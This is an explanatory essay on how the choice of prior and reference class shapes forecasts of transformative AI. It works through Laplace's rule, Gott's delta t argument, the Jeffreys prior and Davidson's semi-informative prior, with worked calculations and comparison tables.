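# How the choice of prior and reference class shapes forecasts of transformative AI

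## What is being forecast, and what a prior and a reference class are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A closely related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Economists, AI researchers and specialist forecasters have tried to predict when one or the other will arrive. They have no past arrivals to count, so their forecasts depend heavily on what they compare AI with and what they assumed before looking at any AI system.

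The resulting dates are far apart. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). Half a year earlier, a large panel of AI scientists, economists and policy researchers answered a similar question, and the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The two groups were forecasting different events, which explains part of the 23-year gap but not most of it.

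### Priors and updating

A prior is the probability a person holds before taking some piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule gives the probability to hold afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

In words: weight each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted what happened, then rescale so that the weights add up to one.

Suppose a research field is trying to build a machine, and the problem is either easy, with a 10% chance of success in each year of work, or hard, with a 1% chance. Ten years pass without success. An easy problem would produce ten straight failures with probability 0.9^10, about 35%, and a hard one with probability 0.99^10, about 90%. Someone who started at even odds now gives "easy" a probability of 0.5 × 0.35 / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.90), or 28%. Someone who started 90% sure that the problem was easy is now 78% sure.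 Although both saw the same ten years and neither made a mistake, the first gives success in the coming year a probability of 3.5% and the second gives it 8%.

More evidence narrows this gap. After fifty years of failure, the two people's estimates are 1.1% and 1.6%. But those failures do little to correct their choice of which success rates to consider. If the person with even odds had taken "hard" to mean one chance in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, their estimate after fifty years would be about 0.15%, roughly seven times lower. A long run of failures is good evidence against high success rates but very weak evidence about which low rate is correct. AI research has aimed at AGI since it began in the 1950s, and if the only evidence is that AGI has not arrived, forecasters are in roughly this position.

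One way to avoid picking is to use an ignorance prior, which is meant to express knowing nothing. The usual version puts equal weight on every possible success rate between 0 and 1. Tom Davidson explains in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving), that under this prior the rate is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.5 and 0.51. Equal weight is a fairly strong assumption, because it puts 90% of the probability on success rates above 10% a year. Someone who adopts it for the machine in the example is therefore 90% sure, before anyone has started work, that the problem is easier than the one labelled "easy" above.

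### Base rates and the outside view

The more common response is to look at similar cases. The reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the new one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. To estimate the chance that a fifty-year-old customer will die this year, an insurer looks up the share of fifty-year-olds who died last year, then adjusts it if she knows the customer smokes.

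The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the outside view, and Kahneman tells the story behind it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He and some colleagues were writing a school curriculum, and each privately estimated how long it would take. The guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the group's one curriculum expert how other such teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert had known this when guessing about two years for their own project, which ended up taking eight.

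The people who guessed two years took the inside view. They thought about their own plan, the chapters already done and the chapters left to do. The outside view uses only the record of comparable projects. A forecaster taking the inside view of AI would consider what today's systems lack and how long each missing piece might take. Davidson deliberately takes an outside view in his report. He leaves out specific ideas about how to build AGI and offers the result as a prior for other people to update.

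People now use "outside view" more loosely, to describe extending a trend line, deferring to experts, or simply feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. Some of these are reasonable, but the evidence for the outside view comes from cases like the curriculum, where a forecaster had statistics on actual predecessors. That evidence does not automatically apply to these other uses.

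### The reference class problem

Unlike Kahneman's team, most forecasters of unusual events have no obvious reference class to consult. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), considers the life expectancy of Kim Jong Un, then 37. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Another possible class is the men of his own family: his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem more relevant than either, and dictators of small countries more relevant still. Continuing to narrow the class eventually leads to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme. Kim is the only member of that class, so it has no base rate.

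The reference class problem is that any single event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the frequencies don't show which class to use. The members of a narrower class are more alike, but there are fewer of them to count.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that this difficulty affects everyone, not only people who think probabilities are frequencies. He goes through the main rival accounts of probability, including the subjectivist one, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Each account, he finds, either meets its own version of the problem or avoids it by giving no guidance about what to believe. A Bayesian doesn't escape the problem by conditioning on everything she knows, because she can do that only if she already has a probability for the outcome given all those facts,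 and explaining where that probability came from raises the same problem.

Hájek does think that half of the puzzle goes away. If every probability is a probability *given* something, then Kim's chance of reaching 80 given that he is a North Korean man and his chance given that he is a dictator are different quantities. They do not conflict, because he has no "real" chance apart from such conditions. The practical half of the puzzle remains, because a person who has to bet on Kim's lifespan still needs one number and must decide which of these to act on.

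Having a lot of data only partly helps with the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert show that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as a hospital or a lender. They also say that these methods cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of transformative AI is an individual case, so the problem remains for anyone forecasting it.

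The candidate reference classes for AI differ widely. *Multitudinous outside views* guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would pick supposedly game-changing technologies that have not yet attracted much investment, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, might pick the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent pace of computers. AI has attracted so much investment since the essay appeared in 2020 that it no longer belongs to the class suggested for Hanson, and such changes in membership are a problem in themselves. Davidson's candidates include ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. Each choice assumes something about what AI is. *Multitudinous outside views* argues more generally that a forecaster needs some model of the world before any class looks natural, and it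 recommends consulting several models.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasters also differ in the event they have in mind. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she describes it as AI capable of speeding up economic growth tenfold. She chose that multiple because growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she acknowledges that this definition leaves open what the system looks like, but she counts that as an advantage because it isolates what people care about.

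Explosive growth is a related milestone that concerns only the economy. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, sets the threshold at 30% annual growth in world output, at which output doubles every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same threshold.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Forecast |
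|---|---|---|
| AGI, for Davidson | Programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost | 8% by 2036, as a prior |
| Transformative AI, for Cotra in 2020 | AI drives world growth of about 20–30% a year | About 50% by 2050, as Davidson reports it |
| Superhuman AI researcher, for Lifland and colleagues | A company would sooner lose all its human AI researchers than its AI ones | Likely in 2027 |
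| AGI, for the panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at up to five times the human's cost | Median 2050 |
| Explosive growth | World output grows 30% a year | At least 10% this century for Davidson; about even odds by 2100 in *Explosive growth from AI automation* |

Some of the differences in the last column are not disagreements, because a person can expect human-level AI and still doubt that it will lead to explosive economic growth. Davidson, for example, gives a probability above 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and a probability above one third that such growth follows if it does. Multiplying the two gives his "at least 10%". He includes the second factor because AI might do most jobs but still leave some essential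 task to humans, which would hold back the rest of the economy.

Davidson's 8% is the probability he thinks a person should assign to AGI before considering how capable current systems are. A forecast of AGI by 2027 already takes those capabilities into account, so the two estimates can differ without contradicting each other.

Cotra's dates need a different correction. Her 2020 model estimated when it would become affordable to train a transformative system, but somebody would then still have to build it, as the forum comment *My timelines are now roughly similar on the object level* points out. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her dates earlier, partly because AI had progressed faster than she expected and partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative".

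Corrections like these close less of the gap between 2027 and 2050 than one might expect. A superhuman AI researcher should arrive before the panel's AGI, because it only has to be good at AI research, while the AGI also has to be good at accounting and law. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That milestone requires more skill than the panel's standard of a 90th-percentile professional, yet the median expert on the panel gives AI only about a 20% chance of meeting the lower standard by 2039.

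The panel's wording pushes its dates back a little, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and they may not agree until some time after it does. But the 2050 figure also assumes that the panel will reach such agreement before 2100, which makes the date earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The median expert considers agreement by then 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% turns a 50% chance by 2050 into about 40%, and a 25% chance by 2039 into the 20% given above. The unconditional median then falls in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because it treats two separate medians as if one person held both views. On balance, correcting for definitions may leave the two groups further apart than the headline dates suggest.

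Forecasts can differ tenfold even when everyone is forecasting the same milestone. The clearest example is from 2023, when Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject, estimated how long it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. *AI Timelines* gives their medians as 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

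Medians exaggerate the conflict somewhat, because the three distributions behind them overlap a good deal, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord also doubts that any definition will stay sharp as the event approaches. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which is plainly visible from the valley but whose edge climbers can't find once they are in the mist. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that AI had already reached AGI. On that reading, the median expert's date is 24 years too late.

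### Three places to disagree

Two forecasters who give different dates may have used different priors, measured different inputs, or forecast different milestones, and how to resolve their disagreement depends on which of these differs.

Differences in priors are the hardest to settle because each side held its prior before seeing the evidence. In Davidson's framework, a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from having expected, before AI research began, that developing AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The decades of failure since then do not lower the probability that far on their own.

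Measured inputs are quantities that people can check, such as the number of researchers, the computing power developers use in training, or the speed of recent progress. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast dates in November 2026 mostly because METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. If that estimate turns out to be too high, they have a clear reason to reverse the change. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

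Differences over the milestone are often the easiest to clear up, by asking what the other person meant. But the milestone also affects the prior, because it suggests which past cases look similar. Someone who defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration of growth will naturally study earlier accelerations, of which there have been perhaps two, farming and industry. If another forecaster defines AGI as a machine that engineers are trying to build, the similar cases are other machines that engineers tried to build, and there are dozens. The two may think they differ only in wording and still end up with unrelated base rates.

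## Starting from ignorance: Laplace's rule applied to AI

A forecaster who cannot decide which past cases resemble AI might try to do without past cases. The oldest method for this is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It estimates the chance of an event from how many times the event could have happened and how many times it did. In Laplace's own example, someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years should bet on tomorrow's sunrise at odds of about 1.8 million to one.

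AGI is the opposite case, with many opportunities and no successes. The observed frequency, zero successes in seventy years, would imply that AGI can never arrive, whereas Laplace's rule gives it a small positive chance.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose each year of AI research has the same unknown probability p of producing AGI, and start from the ignorance prior, with equal weight on every p between 0 and 1. For any particular p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all the values of p gives

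P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same step, the chance of n + k failures in a row is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next k years all fail, once n years already have: (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). So the chance of at least one success is

P(success within k more years, after n failures) = k/(n + k + 1).

For the next year, this probability is 1/(n + 2). It equals the share of successes after adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the real observations. The imagined success is the "virtual success" mentioned throughout this literature.

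*Laplace's Rule of Succession*, on the explainer website Arbital, derives the same result without calculus, using billiard balls. Someone rolls one ball across a table and marks where it stops. They then roll another ball for each year, and the year counts as a success if its ball stops to the left of the mark. The mark could be anywhere, just as p could be anything. If n balls have all stopped to the right of the mark, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1. The next year is a success only if its ball becomes the leftmost of n + 2, and since every ordering is equally likely, the chance of that is 1/(n + 2).

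### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson starts counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. That makes 64 years without AGI by 2020, each counted as a failure. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is then 16/(64 + 16 + 1), or about 20%.

If 2026 ends without AGI, the count is 70 failures with ten years left to 2036, and the chance of AGI by then falls to 10/81, about 12%. Most of that drop comes from the shorter window rather than the six extra failures, because in 2020 the rule gave a 13% chance for the following ten years.

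The rule reaches even odds when k equals n + 1, which is 71 years from now, in 2097. In 2020 the even-odds date was 2085, so six more years without success have pushed it back by twelve. This is an example of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect arises even if the yearly chance of an ending is constant, as long as nobody knows how large that chance is, because each further year of survival is evidence that it is small.

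The distribution is also very lopsided. It gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives within eight years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 639. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen drew a practical lesson from this kind of shape in 2013, in a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, announced in MIRI's *New Paper*. They used a Pareto distribution, which is what Laplace's rule turns into when the trials become very short. It puts more probability on early dates than a less skewed distribution with the same median, so they argued for more emphasis on short-term strategies. (They were forecasting the point at which people will clearly see how much work remains, which should come before AGI itself.)

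### Years, months or decades

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how long a trial lasts, and the choice of a year is arbitrary. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with a seismologist and her assistant, who want to know the chance that an invented region with no earthquakes in the past decade will have none in the next. The seismologist treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into even shorter trials brings the answer closer to 50%.

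The two disagree because they began with different priors, even though both claimed to know nothing about earthquakes. Equal weight on every success rate *per decade* implies a 50% chance of no earthquake in the first decade, while equal weight on every success rate *per year* implies a 1 in 11 chance.

Trial length hardly affects the forecast for AI in 2026. Monthly trials mean 840 failures and 120 months to go, which gives a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years, compared with 12.3% for yearly trials. The choice matters much more for forecasts made at the beginning of the field. A forecaster at Dartmouth would have given AGI an 83% chance of arriving within ten years using two-year trials, 91% using yearly trials and 99% using monthly trials. Trial length stops mattering only after enough time has passed without AGI for all of these highly confident forecasts to have proved wrong.

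### Gott's shortcut

As the trials get shorter, the rule's estimate of the chance of success in the next t years, after T years without success, approaches t/(T + t). For AGI, 70 years without success gives a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance of success in the next 10 years.

The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 without mentioning trials or success rates. His "delta t" argument assumes that a person who observes something is not doing so at a special moment in its existence. The observer is then equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime, with a 50% chance of being in the first half, for example. It follows that the thing will continue for at least Y times its present age with probability 1/(1 + Y). The period of AI research without AGI is now 70 years old. The chance that it lasts another ten years, a seventh of its age, is 1/(1 + 1/7), or 87.5%, which leaves a 12.5%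 chance of AGI within ten years. Gott usually quoted 95% intervals, which here would put AGI between 1.8 and 2,730 years away.

It would be a mistake to treat this as independent support for Laplace. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, works out which prior a person must hold for Gott's formula to be a valid prediction about something whose age they know. The answer is a prior on total durations proportional to 1/T². Laplace's assumption leads to the same place. If AGI arrives at a constant rate λ, the probability density of a wait of length T is λe^(−λT), and giving every λ equal weight yields

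∫₀^∞ λe^(−λT) dλ = 1/T².

So Gott's argument and Laplace's rule are one assumption stated in two ways.

Caves also thinks the delta t argument fails as a justification. In a random sample of dogs, about half are in the first half of their lives, but this does not give a twelve-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24. Once the age is known, the forecast depends entirely on the prior over lifespans. In 1999 Caves found six dogs older than ten and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, with 2:1 odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

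He advises using the formula only when there is no identifiable time scale. Dogs have an obvious one in their typical lifespan, while AGI has no known equivalent, so the formula is more reasonable for AGI than for dogs. But there are records of how long other ambitious technologies took, and a forecaster who ignores them leaves out relevant information.

### Equal weight on what?

Laplace starts by applying the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. This works well for dice, because everyone agrees on the list of possibilities, but badly for continuous quantities, which people can describe in many ways. In the classic demonstration, from 1889, Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's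 endpoints are random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle.

For AI, the same unknown can be described as a yearly chance or as an average wait, since a yearly chance of p means an average wait of 1/p years. Giving equal weight to every yearly chance puts half the probability on average waits of under two years and only 1% on waits of more than a century. Giving equal weight to every average wait between 1 and 1,000 years could just as well express ignorance, but it puts half the probability on waits of more than 500 years. After 70 years without AGI, the first prior gives a 12% chance of AGI within the next ten years, and the second gives 2.7%. The 1,000-year ceiling is also arbitrary. With a ceiling of 100 years, the second figure would be about 15%, and with 10,000 years it would be below half a percent.

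Very low success rates also deserve more weight than Laplace's prior gives them. The forum post *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that many processes rarely succeed and so have rates below 0.0001, but it is hard to think of a reason to expect a rate between 0.3456 and 0.3457.

Statisticians have looked for priors that don't depend on how the unknown is described. The best known is the Jeffreys prior, which gives consistent answers whether the unknown is a probability or the corresponding odds. It weights each rate p in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which favours values close to 0 and 1. About 6% of its weight is on rates below 1%, compared with 1% under Laplace. In Davidson's terms, it uses half a virtual success instead of a whole one, so the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 0.5/(n + 1). After 70 failed annual trials, the chance of success within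 the next ten years is 6.4% (6.5% with monthly trials), roughly half of Laplace's figure.

The Haldane prior has no virtual observations, so after a single failed year it gives AGI no chance of ever arriving. Sevilla and Erdil run into the same problem with a prior chosen so that the unit of time does not affect it. With no successes on record, that prior yields no usable forecast, so they add a virtual success and recover t/(T + t). The virtual success is necessary for the calculation but does not follow from ignorance, and they acknowledge that it makes low rates artificially unlikely.

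Three standard ways of representing ignorance give 12%, 6% and zero, and more years without success will not make them converge. After 7,000 years of failure, the Jeffreys figure would still be about half of Laplace's. Observed successes would bring the estimates closer. Sevilla and Erdil use the 14 most recent earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile to estimate the chance of none before 2030, and get 44% from the prior that ignores time units and 40% from Laplace's rule. AGI has no successes to count, and after the first one the forecast will no longer be needed.

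### When to start counting

The start date should mark a change large enough that failures before it are weak evidence about the chance of success after it. Davidson uses 1956 but also considers 1945, the year of the first digital computer, and 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. A natural later candidate, which he does not consider, is 2012, when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took off. Counting from 2012 leaves only 14 failures and raises the chance of AGI within ten years to 10/25, or 40%.

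| Assumptions | Chance of AGI in the first ten years counted | Chance in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, yearly trials from 1956 | 91% | 12.3% |
| Two-year trials | 83% | 12.2% |
| Monthly trials | 99% | 12.5% |
| Jeffreys prior, yearly trials from 1956 | 82% | 6.4% |
| Uniform prior, yearly trials from 1945 | 91% | 10.9% |
| From 2000 | 91% | 27% |
| From 2012 | 91% | 40% |

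It is reasonable to start the count in 2012 because, if the methods of the 1960s could never have produced AGI, their failure is weak evidence about today's methods. The forum discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly objects that the rule treats all trials alike, although improving technology should make later ones more likely to succeed. Using a later start date is a crude way to allow for that.

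But resetting the count in 2012 also restores Laplace's starting assumptions, which imply that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within the first year and a 91% chance by 2022. Most of the 40% comes from this high starting estimate, which 14 failures have only partly reduced. People also chose 2012 in hindsight, because deep learning turned out to work. Resetting the count at each breakthrough can keep the forecast high indefinitely, and a reset in 2022 would give 67%. A later start date may well be right, but it needs a more sensible starting estimate.

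### The 50% problem, and whether it goes away

The main objection to the whole approach is that, with yearly trials, Laplace's rule gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. Anyone familiar with ambitious research projects would reject that estimate, even if they knew nothing about computers. As Davidson argues, the rule lowers its estimate only in response to failure, whereas a sensible person would have been sceptical before the work began. Correcting the early optimism also lowers today's estimate.

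People in 1956 were optimistic about AI, but the Dartmouth proposal was far from predicting AGI by the following year. It suggested that ten researchers could make "a significant advance" on one or more of several problems in a single summer.

The better defence is that the error fades as observations accumulate. Sevilla and Erdil consider the rule safe once the observation period is long enough to outweigh the prior, and one virtual success and one virtual failure do look negligible next to 70 real failures. But how well this works depends on the number of virtual failures, m, which is also the number of years in which the forecaster originally gave AGI an even chance of arriving. With one virtual success and n years of real failures, the chance of success within k more years is k/(m + n + k). Laplace's rule sets m to 1, which gives a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. The chance is almost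 the same, 11%, if m is 10, but it falls to 6.7% if m is 70 and 2.6% if m is 300.

The defence therefore works for someone who in 1956 would have expected AGI in a decade or so, because their exact estimate no longer matters. It fails for anyone who would have expected AGI to take a century or more, because 70 failures are not enough to outweigh that expectation. Among priors with one virtual success and a 1956 start, no value of m gives more than 12.5%, so Laplace's answer is close to the maximum.

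The long run of failures that is supposed to correct Laplace's prior by diluting it is also strong evidence against that prior. Laplace's rule gave only a 1.4% chance (1 in 71) that AI research would go 70 years without AGI, while the slower prior, with m at 300, gave 81%. If a forecaster in 1956 had put 90% of their confidence in Laplace's prior and 10% in the slower one, then after updating by Bayes' rule they would now have 86% in the slower prior. Their chance of AGI within ten years would be about 4%.

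This doesn't explain where a figure like 300 would come from. Anyone choosing it today knows that AGI did not arrive in the twentieth century. If that knowledge is why 300 seems reasonable, then also updating on the 70 failures counts them twice. Avoiding this requires evidence from outside AI about how hard AGI is to develop, so Davidson replaces the 50% with an annual chance based on the record of past technologies.

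## Davidson's semi-informative prior: a chance per year drawn from past technologies

Davidson built his framework to replace Laplace's rule, which is a special case of it. Both treat AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson's framework has four adjustable inputs, which he sets using common sense and comparisons with other technologies.

| Input | What it controls | Laplace's rule | Davidson's starting point |
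|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance of AGI in the first trial, before any failure | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | The year from which failures count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | A calendar year |

Only the first row differs, and that change lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, from 20% to about 4%.

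Davidson calls the prior "semi-informative" because it uses some of what people know and deliberately ignores the rest. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, reporting how much effort had gone into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. This person knows that ambitious research tends to take decades and that most experts think AGI is possible, but has never heard of language models.

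### The formula

Laplace put equal weight on every possible yearly chance p. Davidson uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. With v virtual successes and f virtual failures, the weight on each p is proportional to

p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(f − 1).

The mean of this distribution is v/(v + f), the share of virtual observations that are successes. This is the first-trial probability, written 1/N. Setting v and f both to 1 makes the distribution flat and gives Laplace's rule, while setting both to 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior.

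A year without AGI multiplies the weight on each p by (1 − p), which has the same effect as adding one to f. After n such years the average is therefore v/(v + f + n). Dividing top and bottom by v, and using the fact that (v + f)/v equals N, gives

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v).

E(p) is the probability a person should give to success in the next trial. The model treats the true chance p as fixed, so only the estimate of it changes. In the formula, N represents the person's scepticism before research began, and n/v represents the scepticism that failure has added since.

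A prior with one virtual success and a first-year chance of 1/N has N − 1 virtual failures. After n years without AGI, the chance of AGI within the next k years is therefore k/(N − 1 + n + k). Someone who chose a first-year chance of 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2255. That prior puts 90% of its weight on yearly chances below 0.8%, whereas Laplace's puts 90% on yearly chances above 10%.

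By the end of 2020 this person had seen 64 failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will be 70 failures and ten years left, and the chance falls to 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the shorter window, since the chance for the ten years after 2020 was 2.7%.

### Goals that scientific fields have set themselves

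Davidson bases the figure of 1/300 on four reference classes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the framework, calls the choice of these classes one of its most important parts. For each class, Davidson estimates how likely success would be within some period, then works backwards to N. If the chance of success within the first T years should be q, then N = 1 + T(1 − q)/q.

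Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is openly trying to build. AGI fits this description, and well-funded organisations are pursuing it today. Such fields have a good record, which he illustrates in a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. In 1895 physicists did not know that electrons existed, and by 1970 they had the standard model, which covers every fundamental force except gravity. In 1930 nobody knew of the strong nuclear force, and by 1951 there was a nuclear power plant. Before 1900 nobody had made a sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine, and by 1969 people had walked on the moon. The eleven advances on his list took a median of 75 years.

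If AGI resembles these, a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50 seems natural. Davidson's optimistic estimate is 1/50, an even chance within 50 years. His conservative estimate is 1/300, a 25% chance within a century. He also sets a floor of 1/3000, because he thinks it would be unreasonable to give such a field less than a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a hundred years. Davidson raises the floor to roughly 1/950, a 5% chance within 50 years, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the same work.

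Davidson picked his examples because they succeeded, which biases the estimate. He cuts his conservative estimate by a factor of three to allow for this, and gives two reasons why the bias may be modest. First, a trial only counts if a serious field keeps working for the whole year, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects. Second, most experts believe AGI is feasible, which is not true of a typical failed project.

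Neither reason is much help in deciding how large the correction should be. Going from 1/100 to 1/300 only halves the chance of success within a century, from 50% to 25%. If just one in ten comparable goals succeeded within a century, the first-trial probability would be about 1/900, and the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, would be 1.6% instead of the 4.2% implied by 1/300. Estimating the correction would require a list of goals that people wrote down in advance, including the ones they never reached. Davidson suggests collecting such predictions from 1850 to 1920, or testing the framework on what people in 1920 expected to be a big deal, but he did neither.

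The list has other faults, and some bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Steam power counts as taking 148 years because the clock runs until 1860, when steam engines supplied 80% of power in the United States, even though the first commercial engine was working in 1712. Davidson's definition of AGI requires it to exist and be affordable but not to be widely adopted, so cases like steam make the wait look too long. The standard model is a poor fit because no physicist in 1895 was trying to produce it. Davidson notes that open-ended exploration may succeed more often than the pursuit of a goal fixed in advance.

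*Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* describes the list as an "intuition pump" and defends a 25% chance per century on the grounds that it "feels roughly right". The central estimate therefore comes from a judgement that may be sound, but that the historical record constrains only loosely. It is not a base rate in the sense that the curriculum expert's 40% was.

### Technologies that researchers are attempting now

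If being the goal of a serious field is enough to give AGI a decent chance of success, the same should hold for other ambitious projects, and the method could predict implausibly many world-changing inventions. Davidson uses this as a check. He supposes that researchers in 2020 were working on ten potentially transformative technologies, and that the expected number to arrive within ten years should be less than one half. From this he derives a first-trial probability below 1/100. Requiring the expected number to be less than one quarter lowers the limit to 1/300.

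The arithmetic can be roughly reproduced. If one technology arrives every 20 years on average, and ten projects are equally likely to produce it, each project has a 1/200 chance per year. AI's annual chance would have to start at about 1/136 to fall to 1/200 by 2020, after 64 years without success. The stricter version gives a starting chance of about 1/336.

This is a very good test in principle, because a method that makes absurd predictions elsewhere is probably also wrong about AI. But someone has to decide which projects count as transformative and how many to expect, and either number could easily be off by a factor of two. Davidson calls the class weakly informative and has very little confidence in the exact figures.

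### Developments that transformed work and society

Some people doubt that AGI is coming soon because it would change so much, and changes that large are rare. We can quantify this doubt by comparing AGI with past transformations. Davidson suggests the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution as good candidates.

Technology advances far faster now than it did in the Bronze Age, so Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Two transformations in 10,000 years would average out to a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, but because most progress is recent, his assumption raises the modern chance to 1 in 130. He treats this as an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI, since the next transformation might be something else.

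The choice between counting years and counting progress matters much more here than any detail of the calculation. As of 2020, a first-trial probability of 1/5000 would give about a 0.3% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/130 would give 7.7%. Davidson's assumption is more plausible, but two events are too few to test it.

If AGI would matter more than farming or industry did, the class contains no past cases, and the forecaster must again assign a probability to something that has never happened. Davidson rates the class as somewhat informative.

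### Mathematical conjectures

AGI may depend on one deep insight, in which case the history of notable mathematical conjectures might be relevant. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, looked at how long such conjectures had stayed open, without selecting them for difficulty. According to Davidson, the data imply that mathematicians had about a 1 in 170 chance of settling an open conjecture in the next year of research. Using 1/170 as the first-trial probability gives a 6% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

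This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least informative because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. AI systems now settle notable conjectures, so the 1/170 rate is no longer a good guide to how long an open one will last. It is still a fair summary of how quickly people solved such problems on their own, which is the relevant comparison for someone estimating in 1956 how long AGI would take.

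### Settling on 1/300

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious scientific fields | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
| Transformative developments | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Technologies researchers are attempting now | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
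| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson does not find a formula helpful for combining these. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, prefers the higher end, and picks "~1/300, perhaps higher" if he has to name one number. He adds that another person could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

The evidence limits the annual chance more from above than from below. Two classes give upper limits, and the conjectures give an estimate not far below them, so there are several independent reasons to avoid a number much above 1/100. Only the record of scientific fields gives a lower limit. If a reader finds that record unconvincing, perhaps because it omits the failures, nothing else in the framework rules out 1/5000.

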